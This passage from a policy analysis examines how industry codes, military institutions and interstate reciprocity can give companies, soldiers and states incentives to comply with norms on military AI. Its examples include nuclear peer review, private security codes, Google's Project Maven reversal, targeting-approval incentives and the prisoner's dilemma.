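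The code did help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured how much an accident at one chemical company harmed the others. The harm grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the code existed. Members could therefore benefit from the code without polluting less. This should make investors cautious when a defence company offers its signature on an AI code as proof of good conduct.

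### How nuclear operators made peer review matter

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They knew that another accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country. INPO's founding chairman described each licensee as "a hostage of each other licensee".

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. The institute's teams of about 20 people inspected each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years. About a third of each team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other operators for that one inspection. Each team spent two weeks at the plant and graded it from 1 (best)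 to 5.

Once a year, INPO's president read out every site's grade to the 26 chief executives in a private room. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 required the plant to shut down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. Only the sites with a 1 were then named at dinner, in front of the whole conference. Because the executives understood the technical problems, they could not dismiss criticism from one another as ignorance.

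A bad grade also cost operators money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual company that insures their plants against damage and lost output, charged lower premiums for sites with top grades. An operator that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, or risk losing its cover. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the insurer now receives copies of the evaluation reports. INPO can take a persistent problem to a company's board and eventually suspend the company's membership. If an operator breaks federal rules and does not report it, INPO has to make sure the NRC finds out.

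From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down, and an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. By then INPO had pressed the company for more than three years, so peer pressure had not been enough without the regulator's power to close the plant.

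Emergency shutdowns and workers' radiation exposure fell substantially over INPO's first three decades. INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because all US operators belong to it, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC regulated the same plants throughout. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has said that some inspections lacked rigour and that INPO's dependence on industry money may compromise it. Still, unlike Responsible Care, INPO had regular inspections by people from outside the company, grades that affected insurance premiums, and a regulator that could act on what the inspectors found.

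Suppliers of military AI could copy the inspections and the private grading, which would suit classified work. The shared risk is harder to copy. If one company's targeting software kills civilians, the army may buy from a competitor, which would then have little reason to help the first company improve. Insurance would also have less effect. Moreira Tomei and colleagues describe commercial building owners who replaced their roofs to get better insurance rates, but those owners, like nuclear operators, were insuring their own property. A software supplier does not own the property its mistakes destroy, and it is unlikely to have to pay foreign victims. Many commercial policies also exclude war damage.

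New companies may not feel bound by the arrangement the older operators accepted. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reported that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. One of the others said it was too early to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors, which is reasonable for a company with a very different design. But most of the new developers have never built a reactor and have not seen the savings from fewer shutdowns that persuaded the older companies. Similarly, investor-funded arms start-ups have a product to deliver and have not experienced an accident that damaged their whole industry. The NRC's chair has defended plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, but INPO was effective partly because it had the regulator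 behind it.

### Private security companies

Private security companies are the closest parallel to suppliers of military AI because they also sell services connected with the use of force, often to governments and in places that outsiders can't easily reach. In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad. A year later, 17 states agreed on the Montreux Document, which Switzerland and the ICRC initiated. It restates the existing law on such companies and lists good practices for the states that hire, host or license them. Like the Political Declaration on military AI, it is not binding.

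In November 2010, 58 companies, including Blackwater (by then called Xe Services), signed the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, which covers the use of force, the vetting and training of guards, and the reporting of incidents. About 700 companies had signed by 2013, when governments, companies and civil society groups founded the International Code of Conduct Association to oversee the code. The Association charged fees, required certification and could investigate complaints. Only about 135 companies joined at the start. Some of the others may have closed or left the business, but the drop suggests that many had signed mainly because signing was free.

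Some governments gave companies a commercial reason to take part. The US State Department required bidders for its main contract to protect diplomats to be members of the Association. The Pentagon required its security contractors to meet a related management standard, and a Swiss law in force since 2015 requires companies that provide security services abroad from Switzerland to sign up to the code. A company that depended on such contracts could lose most of its income if it lost its membership. Such requirements raise w in the supplier's inequality, which is the effect of compliance on the chance of winning a contract, without the ministry having to write a code itself.

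The Association can suspend or expel a company, but it appears to have removed members mostly for unpaid fees or missing certificates, not after public findings of abuse. It handles many complaints confidentially, so outsiders can't tell whether serious abuses by members are rare or the Association rarely confirms them. Companies also hire their own certifiers, the same arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat.

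The heaviest known penalties came from governments and courts rather than the industry code. Blackwater lost its State Department work in Iraq in 2009 after the Iraqi government refused it a licence. An American court convicted four of its guards in 2014, though President Trump pardoned them in 2020. Triple Canopy, another early signatory, paid $2.6 million in 2017 to settle a whistleblower's suit under the False Claims Act, which alleged that it had billed the Pentagon for guards in Iraq who had not passed the required shooting test. These cases show which institutions were able to punish a security company, but not that the code failed, because both companies' conduct predated it.

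The code also has little influence on companies whose customers don't ask for it. The Russian company Wagner, which fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, never joined. The effect of a code for military AI would likewise depend on how many large buyers required it.

### Landmines and cluster bombs

As part of the campaign against landmines, Human Rights Watch identified 47 American companies that had helped to make anti-personnel mines and asked them to promise never to do so again. Seventeen had agreed by 1997, including the electronics company Motorola. Alliant Techsystems, a major producer of mines, refused. Motorola sold phones and chips to the public, and the promise cost it almost nothing because mine components were a negligible part of its business. The United States had also banned exports of these mines in 1992, which left companies less business to give up.

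Landmines were easier to campaign against than military AI. Deminers could dig up a mine, but a strike leaves no physical trace of the software that suggested the target. Campaigners could also explain in a sentence why it was wrong to leave a mine in a field. They wanted companies to stop making mines altogether, and it is easier to check whether a company has stopped making something than whether it makes it carefully.

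Investors joined the campaign against cluster munitions, which scatter smaller bombs over a wide area and often leave some unexploded. Norway's state pension fund, one of the world's largest investors, excluded the American company Textron in January 2009 for making them. Textron kept making them for another seven years. When one fund sells its shares, another investor buys them, so selling affects the company only if enough investors stay away to make raising money more expensive. If a company with $3 billion of debt had to pay 0.1 percentage points more in interest, it would lose $3 million a year. It might drop a weapon that earned less than that to avoid the loss, but not one that earned much more.

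In August 2016 Textron announced that it would stop making its cluster weapon. The company said that sales depended on foreign customers and that the political climate had made it hard to get US export approval. A few months earlier the Obama administration had held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia after reports of civilian casualties in Yemen. Campaigners credited years of stigma and pressure on investors. Both accounts may be partly right, since stigma probably helped make the exports politically awkward. But the timing suggests that losing customers mattered more to Textron than losing shareholders.

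After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several European fund managers relaxed their rules against owning arms makers, and some came to regard defence as a social good. Many still exclude makers of weapons banned by treaty. No treaty bans poorly tested targeting systems, so investors who want to avoid them have no list to follow. They could instead ask a supplier for independent test results before investing, when a start-up is most likely to agree.

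### What changed at Google

In March 2018 the press revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms, but did not rule out other work for the armed forces.

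The protest met all the conditions for social pressure. Employees knew and cared about the project, and Google was competing hard for AI researchers, who could easily find work elsewhere. The Maven contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, though Google's staff expected it to grow. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, including Palantir, as it later turned to other developers when Anthropic refused its terms.

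In February 2025 Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance. Its executives wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead in the field. They argued that companies and governments with democratic values should work together, including on national security.

Several things had changed since 2018. Russia's war in Ukraine and rivalry with China had made defence work more respectable, and some engineers now saw it as a duty. Google also depended less on the goodwill of any one employee. It cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Competitors had become more open to military work too. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to US defence agencies that November. There was also more money at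 stake, as the Pentagon had chosen Google in December 2022 as one of four companies to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. It is hard to say which change mattered most, because they all favoured military work and happened over the same few years.

Employees and users still have some influence. OpenAI, for example, amended its Pentagon agreement after protests in March 2026. But a promise that a company can delete from its website offers little protection once the pressure to keep it fades. If Google had written its limits into long-term contracts with customers or investors, it would have needed their consent to drop those limits.

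### A code for military AI?

Technology companies have signed pledges about weapons, but no inspectors or penalties back them. In 2018 Google DeepMind and many other organisations promised not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. In 2022 six robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics and the Chinese company Unitree, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots. Two years later Chinese state television showed soldiers exercising with a rifle-carrying robot dog that resembled a Unitree model. Unitree said it did not sell to the army. That may well be true, since a buyer can resell a robot or add a gun to it.

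No industry code with inspections and penalties appears to be in force for military AI suppliers. *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) suggests that armed forces explore standard certificates for the safety and reliability of AI, which developers would need to win contracts. This would resemble the rules for private security companies more than Responsible Care, because a supplier without a certificate would lose business.

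Ministries would probably have to penalise companies that break a shared code, because American competition law limits how far rival companies can punish one another for doing so, as King and Lenox point out. A ministry would not raise that problem by refusing to buy from a company that has lost its certificate. It could also adopt the Gujarat experiment's rules for choosing and paying inspectors. Suppliers could contribute staff for inspections, as nuclear operators do, provided nobody inspected their own employer or a direct competitor. Keeping inspectors away from competitors would be difficult in a field with only a few large companies.

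## Incentives inside the armed forces

A ministry can stop buying from a supplier that breaks the rules, but it has to keep its own army. The army's compliance depends on many people's choices, so a government can endorse every declaration and still fail to comply because a tired sergeant skips a step. Officials decide whether a system is ready to field, commanders decide where crews may use it and how fast they must work, and operators decide whether to approve, refuse or re-examine each of its recommendations.

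### What people gain by hurrying

Officials currently have strong reasons to field equipment quickly. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Hegseth told senior Pentagon and military officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction", and to report each case to the task force that coordinates these weapons. The order responds to a real danger, since unauthorised drones have been flying over American bases. But an official who spends three more weeks on tests now leaves a written record of delay, while approving a faulty weapon may go unnoticed unless the weapon fails and somebody traces the failure back to the approval.

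Career incentives can have the same effect. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin work by October 2027, and the project's leaders set a deadline of 4 December 2026 for giving the services direction on career fields in robotics (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Officers who choose this path will want to show that they put drones into service. Before promoting them, the services could also require them to show that they know when a system should not be used.

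A commander answers mainly for the mission and the lives of the unit's soldiers. *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint*, a study based on surveys and interviews of US Army cadets and soldiers, describes a "combatant's trilemma", in which protecting civilians competes with military advantage and with protecting one's own side. Training could shift soldiers' preferences, but it may have to be intensive before they accept more risk to themselves to protect civilians.

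An operator may care most about avoiding blame. Suppose targeting software is right 95 per cent of the time. Refusing a genuine target brings 4 units of blame if anyone notices, and the chance of that is 50 per cent. Approving a wrong target brings 100 units if it is discovered, but the chance of that is only 10 per cent. A second look would catch every error but brings 1 unit of blame, because it annoys waiting colleagues.

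The expected blame is 1.9 for refusing (0.95 × 0.5 × 4) and 0.5 for approving (0.05 × 0.1 × 100), so the operator approves at once. If investigators discovered half of all wrong strikes, the expected blame for approving would rise to 2.5, and taking a second look would be the best choice. If the commander also allowed no time for a second look, the operator would do best to refuse every target, including the 95 per cent that are genuine. More accountability therefore helps only if operators also have time to check.

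### What makes soldiers hold back

Two studies for the ICRC give a fuller account of why soldiers follow the law or break it. For *The roots of behaviour in war* (2004), Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard reviewed earlier research and reanalysed a 1999 survey of about 15,000 civilians and combatants in 15 war zones. They also gave questionnaires to around a hundred fighters and former fighters in each of four countries (Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, the Republic of the Congo and Georgia), and to ICRC staff who teach the law.

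Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard found that almost everyone accepted that war has limits, but agreement weakened on specific questions, such as whether fighters may attack civilians who help the enemy. They explained the gap partly by group pressure and obedience, which let a soldier pass responsibility to comrades or superiors. Violations seemed to come less often from criminal orders than from the lack of a specific order to obey the law, or from a hint that nobody would mind. Fighters also made excuses, such as that the enemy had behaved worse, and used euphemisms like "dealing with a target". Killing at long range or through a screen made excuses easier.

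Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard concluded that training, strict orders and effective sanctions were the best ways to secure respect for the law. They wanted superiors to punish even minor offences, because each breach makes the next one easier to accept. They also advised the ICRC to teach law rather than morality, since rules set clearer limits than values do. However, their evidence on conduct is indirect, because they measured "application" of the law by what people said they intended to do.

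Terry and McQuinn revisited these conclusions in *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018). Their chapter on regular armies uses Andrew Bell's surveys of and interviews with 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers. In one experiment, Australian soldiers had to advise a commander on whether to strike a bomb-maker, a high-value target, in a residential area, when the strike would probably kill civilians. Some received no further information. Others learned that the unit's legal officer considered the strike unlawful, that most of the unit considered it unethical, or both. Officers' support for the strike fell most when they heard both objections. Soldiers in the ranks reacted less than officers to either objection.

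A related experiment varied the share of comrades who objected between 25, 50 and 75 per cent. These objections moved soldiers towards restraint, but raising the share beyond half had progressively less additional effect, so an army may not need to convince everyone.

Terry and McQuinn found that soldiers feared punishment under their own country's military law much more than under IHL itself. Informal norms and "army values" influenced soldiers more than either body of law, which was the main disagreement with the earlier study. They recommend teaching both the law and the values behind it. Loyalty among soldiers can also undermine the rules. In Australia, 11 formal investigations between 1971 and 2009 failed to end abuse within the forces, partly because soldiers shield one another.

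The best evidence on conduct concerns training. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American units whose officers had more intensive training in restraint used less violence against civilians, even after allowing for the officers' ability as combat leaders. *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war* (Bell, 2024) uses US Army surveys and also reports that training had significant effects on attitudes and behaviour. Officers who seek out such training may already be more careful, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

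The method of training matters as well. At Australia's Royal Military College, instructors deprived cadets of sleep and food for a week and then tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts, and many took part. When the instructors played back anonymised recordings, the cadets were shocked, and said they had learned more from this than from anything else.

### Approving a target in seconds

None of this research tested people who approve a machine's recommendations, and a soldier filling in a questionnaire has far more time than an operator in a war. Still, some of the lessons apply fairly directly.

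An order to use "appropriate care" leaves the operator to guess what the commander wants, and if the commander also demands more targets, the operator will conclude that speed matters most. A useful order would name the checks, such as looking at a second source and at recent footage for signs of civilians, and set a pace that allows time for them. If the checks take three minutes per target, one operator can check 160 targets in an eight-hour shift. A commander who expects 480 approvals per shift leaves one minute for each, even if the written order requires all the checks.

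Operators should practise rejecting a machine's mistaken recommendations when they are tired and under pressure. In an exercise, instructors could hide ten known errors among 200 recommendations and count how many each operator catches. This would measure how carefully operators check recommendations without waiting for a fatal mistake. An operator who caught only two would need more training or a slower queue. If everyone on a team caught only two, their commander would have to explain why.

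Team composition may matter too. An operator alone at a screen has no comrades to object. Two people who judge separately before seeing each other's answer provide a better check than a second person who only confirms the first. Commanders should also repeat the rules after the unit has lost someone, which Terry and McQuinn identify as the most important time to do so. The unit's targeting queue should not run at full speed that evening.

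Human judgement does not guarantee correct targeting. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to approaching enemies, so Ramos gave permission to fire. The soldiers fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the sources might have changed the outcome, but still opposes letting a machine make such decisions in close ground combat. Ramos adds that autonomous weapons may work in simpler surroundings, such as the open ocean.

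The case suggests that decision-support software should show operators which sources are independent and what evidence there is against approving the target, because this gives them more reason to pause. An interface that shows five green lights encourages approval, even if all five depend on the same camera.

### Who signs for an autonomous weapon

Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, senior officials review most autonomous weapons before crews receive them. The directive's definition of autonomous weapons covers those that choose and attack targets on their own after activation, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Exceptions to the review include some weapons that defend bases and ships under human supervision.

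A new drone that picks its own targets would go through these steps, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) sets out:

1. It needs the ordinary legal review that any weapon does.
2. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must all approve it.
3. Before fielding, the first two must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.
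4. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

A working group that includes the Pentagon's general counsel and its operational test office supports the process. Because several officials must sign, no single official can approve the weapon and later blame a subordinate. But the signers also answer to a secretary who wants weapons fielded faster, and sharing the blame may leave each of them feeling little of it.

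Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the review. Around the time of the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense reported that no programme was known to have been required to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to qualify, or officials had waived the review. The Pentagon had still revealed little by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress must now be notified of each waiver and given a description of the weapon, according to the legal database AGORA. This requirement gives the deputy secretary some reason to use waivers sparingly.

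Software that recommends targets for a person to approve falls outside the definition, so armed forces can use it without the senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating a software-driven kill chain as a weapon system would require a new definition. There is a good case for one, because a tool that proposes thousands of targets can affect far more people than one drone, but sending every intelligence program to three under secretaries would overwhelm them. A sensible threshold might be whether the software names or ranks specific people or objects for attack.

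In June 2026 the White House ordered an update to the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. No revised text appears to have become public by early December. Annual reviews could keep the rules up to date with the technology, or make it easier to loosen them a little each year. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty update could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement.

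The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition. Liang reports that the Senate committee tried to clarify the phrase in its draft defence bill by listing features a weapon must have, such as a way for operators to stop it. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not describe the judgement itself. It is easy to check that a weapon has a stop button, but harder to establish whether anyone had time to think before deciding not to press it.

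### Officers, lawyers and courts

Britain relies more on named officers within each command. Responsible AI Senior Officers see that each command follows Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the November 2024 directive on AI projects. Naming one person makes it harder for a command to lose the responsibility between departments. An officer's influence still depends on whether they can stop a project and who decides their next promotion. The Responsible AI Senior Officers produced a report in 2025. Such reports put pressure on a command if they show where it fell short and whether it fixed the problem by the following year, but not if they only describe good practice in general terms.

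Britain's wording also leaves room for interpretation. JSP 936 refers to "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, while the policy behind it uses the phrase "meaningful human control". NATO's phrase is "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A British officer in a NATO headquarters could reasonably ask which applies. None of the three specifies how long to look at a target, so each command would have to add that detail in its own orders.

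Military lawyers can stop an unlawful strike before it happens, and the bomb-maker experiment suggests that officers listen to them. Soldiers in both armies generally rated training by military legal officers poorly, because they saw these officers as generalists from headquarters with no combat experience. Lawyers who have worked beside targeting teams and know how the software fails would probably have more influence.

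It also matters whom the lawyers work for. Under Hegseth's November memo, completed legal reviews of counter-drone weapons go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the task force that is meant to get those weapons into use. This may well save time, but the adviser is a colleague of the people waiting for approval, so the general counsel's office needs to be free to send a review back.

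Criminal law provides the heaviest sanction. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates committed. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

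The doctrine fits AI errors badly because it applies only when somebody has committed a crime. Software cannot commit one, and an operator who honestly mistook a lorry for a rocket launcher usually has not. A commander who learns of a fault and ignores it faces much greater legal risk. In the earlier vehicle-finding example, nearly three-quarters of the software's flags on the road behind the lines were wrong. A commander who had read that figure and still ordered crews to strike every flagged vehicle would struggle to argue that the deaths were accidental.

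Commanders could be tempted not to ask about error rates. A ministry can remove the temptation by making every commander sign for the software's test results, including the conditions in which it fails, before a unit may use it. The signature would improve compliance more than another statement that humans remain responsible, because a prosecutor or disciplinary board could use the signature as evidence.

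A commander gains little from discovering that a strike hit a family, while people whose job is to study civilian harm have a professional reason to look. In 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm and halved its operational test office. Liang reports that the latest budget request would reduce the test office's funding by two-thirds. Supporters of such cuts can argue that commanders and their lawyers already have a legal duty to protect civilians, and that another office slows them down. But with fewer people studying civilian harm, it is less likely to be discovered, so operators have less reason to take a second look.

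### Points for strikes

Ukraine rewards fighting units for verified strikes with points they can spend on equipment in the Brave1 market. The products sold there reportedly pass a legal and ethical review.

The arrangement is attractive to a country fighting a larger enemy because it can direct scarce drones to crews who use them well and lets crews choose what works without waiting for headquarters. Verification also gives units a reason to keep evidence that armies often lack.

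A legal review of a drone cannot establish that each later attack is lawful, and confirming that a strike hit a vehicle does not show who was in it. If the rules reward only verified strikes, a crew that calls off an attack because a child walks into view uses up time and battery power and earns nothing.

Suppose a unit earns 10 points for each valid strike (all figures are invented). If it attacks quickly, it makes 200 strikes in a month, of which 20 hit the wrong target, and earns 1,800 points for the other 180. If it checked each target more carefully, it would make 160 strikes with only two errors and earn 1,580 points, 220 fewer.

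The ministry could deduct points for wrong strikes. If verifiers found half of them, the deduction would have to exceed about 24 points per error for the careful method to earn more points. But crews that choose which footage to submit could leave out their mistakes, and a unit that lost many points would have fewer drones to defend itself and the soldiers next to it.

A bonus might work better. If units that passed a random audit of their target checks earned 20 per cent more per strike, the careful unit would receive 1,896 points and come out ahead. Auditors would need the records of every flight, including those that ended without a strike, and could compare them with the number of drones the unit had received. The auditors should come from outside the unit's chain of command, since its commander also wants the points. If the total supply of equipment is fixed, the bonus would leave fewer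 drones for units that cannot show how they chose their targets.

Checking targets has a military drawback even with the bonus. In the example, it prevents 18 wrong strikes but also gives up 22 valid ones, and some of the enemy vehicles that escape will kill Ukrainians. The ministry could limit the full check to places where civilians are likely to be, and let crews work faster against armoured vehicles on parts of the front line that are empty of civilians.

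### Reporting mistakes without blame

Audits cover only a sample, and operators see many more faults than audits find. Civil aviation uses no-blame reporting to encourage people in similar positions to speak up. A pilot or controller who reports an honest mistake or a near miss is not punished for it, though the protection normally excludes crimes and deliberate misconduct. Analysts look for patterns across reports and warn everyone who might meet the same problem.

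The effect of reporting schemes on safety is hard to isolate. A successful scheme brings in more reports, so a rising count may reflect more honesty, more errors or both. Flying has also become safer for many other reasons, including better aircraft. Export control is partly similar. Boeing and RTX disclosed violations themselves, but nobody knows how many they would have disclosed without the prospect of lower penalties.

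The argument for pooling reports on military AI is strong even without a good estimate of the benefit. Suppose a targeting program fails in the same way at dusk about once a year in each of 60 units. Each unit sees one odd event and probably forgets it. If a third of them report it, a central office receives 20 reports in a year and could notice the pattern within months. It could then ask the supplier for a repair or tell units not to use the program at dusk.

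Armed forces could report mistakes even when operations are secret. They could send reports over a classified network to analysts with clearance, who would remove names and units before sending out a warning. The supplier would need the technical data but not the location of the operation. The Australian cadets' recordings are a small example of how people can learn from anonymised mistakes. Anonymity is harder to protect when only one unit has the system, because everybody will know who sent the report.

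Civilian deaths are a bigger problem for a reporting scheme, because states have to investigate possible war crimes and no reporting office can promise immunity to someone who may have committed one. An operator who sees that a strike has killed civilians cannot be sure how a prosecutor will view it, and may stay silent. A military scheme could give full protection for near misses, where nobody was hurt, and send cases with casualties to investigators. Its best information would then be about errors that somebody caught in time. The investigators could still share the technical cause of the other cases once they had established it.

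The scheme should also belong to an office that does not buy the systems or run the operations. Otherwise a report of a fault would go to the official who had approved the weapon. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress included some form of AI incident reporting. Soldiers who protect one another from outside scrutiny would watch closely what happened to the first few who reported, and that would largely determine whether others used the scheme.

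### Does restraint help win wars?

Many commanders see careful rules as good tactics. In Afghanistan, international forces adopted an approach known as "courageous restraint", holding back from some lawful strikes because killing civilians could turn a village towards the insurgents. Terry and McQuinn cite a survey experiment by Lyall, Blair and Imai, which found that harm by the international forces increased support for the Taliban, but harm by the Taliban did not increase support for the international forces.

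Commanders also have reason to order target checks without any ethical argument, because checks save ammunition and protect their own soldiers, as the wounding of the Rangers shows. On the road behind the lines, the vehicle-finding software flagged 67 vehicles, 49 of them civilian. Checking all 67 would prevent 49 wasted attacks, or about one for every 1.4 checks.

At the front, the same software flagged 475 vehicles, 25 of them civilian. The commander would have to order 19 checks on average to prevent one error, and each check might let a real target escape. In purely military terms, the checks may no longer be worthwhile, although 25 civilian vehicles are still in danger.

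The Afghan finding is also limited because it measured opinions and comes from a counter-insurgency, in which both sides needed the population's support. An army fighting another state's forces may gain little from the goodwill of civilians on the far side of the front. Protecting its own troops also matters more when the enemy can shoot back within minutes. Commanders in such a war will still have reasons to want accurate software, but they will have fewer self-interested reasons to accept delays to protect civilians.

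## Incentives between states

Reciprocity, the main incentive between enemies, means that one state's conduct depends on how another has treated it. A commander who gains nothing directly from protecting enemy civilians may still order it if the enemy protects the commander's own people in return. Under alliance conditions, a state gets something it wants from a partner, such as weapons or a place in a joint operation, only if it meets the partner's requirements. Public monitoring means that somebody outside the armed forces collects and publishes evidence of what states do. Monitoring doesn't punish anyone by itself, but it gives voters, partners and rivals the information they need to react.

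If a country promises that a person will approve every drone attack and then quietly drops the rule, its enemy might do the same. This reciprocity makes the war more dangerous for civilians on both sides. A partner that supplies the drones' software might enforce a condition of the alliance by withholding updates. A research group might publish footage of the attacks, prompting questions in the country's parliament.

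### A prisoner's dilemma

Fewer than half of the states at the A Coruña summit signed its text. According to Waldersee, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

In the standard version of this dilemma, two rivals each decide whether to keep a costly limit, such as human approval of every attack. The numbers show what a state gains from each outcome:

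| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps the limit | 3 | 0 |
| State cheats | 5 | 1 |

Each state does better by cheating, whatever its rival does. If the two states choose only once, both cheat and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if neither had cheated.

Restraint becomes possible if states face the choice repeatedly. Suppose each state keeps the limit until it sees the other cheat, then abandons it for good. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives the next round relative to the present one. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − d). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if d is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. For a government that expects to lose a war within months, d may well be below 0.5.

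If the rival notices only after three rounds, the cheat gets 5 in each of those rounds. Keeping the agreement then requires d³ to be at least 0.5, so d must be at least about 0.79. For a government with d = 0.7, restraint is worth 10. It would keep the agreement if the rival notices after one round, because cheating is then worth about 7.3, but break it if the rival takes three, because cheating is then worth about 12.1.

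Accidents also make restraint harder. Suppose each round carries a 20 per cent chance that a malfunction is mistaken for cheating and ends the agreement. Even if the rival notices real cheating at once, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625 (0.5 ÷ 0.8), because a state has less reason to protect an agreement that will probably collapse anyway. A more forgiving rival would reduce this problem but would also leave more real cheating unpunished.

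### Which norms need a rival's cooperation

Limits on autonomous weapons are harder to verify than limits on missiles. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and American and Soviet inspectors counted each other's missiles. But a drone that attacks on its own can look exactly like one that waits for a pilot's approval. The difference may be a software setting, which an army could change across its whole fleet the night before an attack, so an inspector's finding could be out of date after the next update. A state that allowed inspections would also have to show a rival how its weapon recognises targets, which would help the rival to fool the weapon.

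According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang argued that secrecy makes any rule on military AI extremely hard to verify, and that China and the United States each fear the other would benefit from the rules while breaking them. Jin sees this as one reason neither country signed the declaration at A Coruña.

But many of the agreed norms do not create a prisoner's dilemma. If an army spends 1 on reliability tests that prevent losses of 3, it gains 2 whatever its rival does. The same is generally true of training operators and fitting an off switch. If an army neglects these things, the cause is more likely to be one of the problems described in earlier sections, such as rushed officials or a lack of test ranges, which a promise from its rival would not solve. The time needed for testing is a partial exception,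 since a long test programme can let a rival get ahead.

The dilemma does exist for limits that mainly protect people on the other side, such as a requirement to check every target in a town a second time. An army that keeps such a limit loses some genuine targets, and most of the benefit goes to the enemy's civilians. Brekelmans said that developing AI quickly and working on its responsible use go "hand-in-hand". His claim is right about reliability but less convincing about limits of this kind.

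### How enemies have treated each other

In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, the political scientist James Morrow (2007) concluded from data on real wars that reciprocity restrains armies, especially when both sides have ratified the relevant treaty. *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) describes the data, which cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case is one state's treatment of one enemy on one of nine issues, such as France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. The researchers used histories and press reports to score how serious and frequent the violations were.

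In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, draft chapters based on the same research, Morrow (2009) counts 947 cases with direct evidence. States complied fully in 41 per cent of them and largely in another 32 per cent. Compliance was low in 21 per cent, and in the other 6 per cent states committed serious violations so often that the rule hardly mattered.

Enemies tended to behave alike. In more than 90 per cent of 1,066 comparisons, the two sides were no more than one level apart on this four-level scale. But the scale is short and most scores are high, so roughly three-quarters of the pairs, or somewhat more, would be that close even if the two sides' conduct were unrelated. Morrow's fuller statistical analysis still found reciprocity after allowing for other factors, though the responses were not an exact tit-for-tat.

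When both sides had ratified a treaty, their responses to each other's violations were 28 to 162 per cent stronger than in other cases, and full compliance was somewhat more likely. Democracies that had ratified also complied more, but ratification alone made little difference to other governments' compliance. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record, partly because they carried out most of the century's major bombing campaigns and no treaty in force dealt specifically with aerial bombing.

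Moral restraint without reciprocity was rare. Morrow looked for cases where one side behaved well even though its enemy often committed serious violations. In most of them, the restrained side had little ability to retaliate. Only seven cases looked like a deliberate choice, and all seven concerned the treatment of the wounded.

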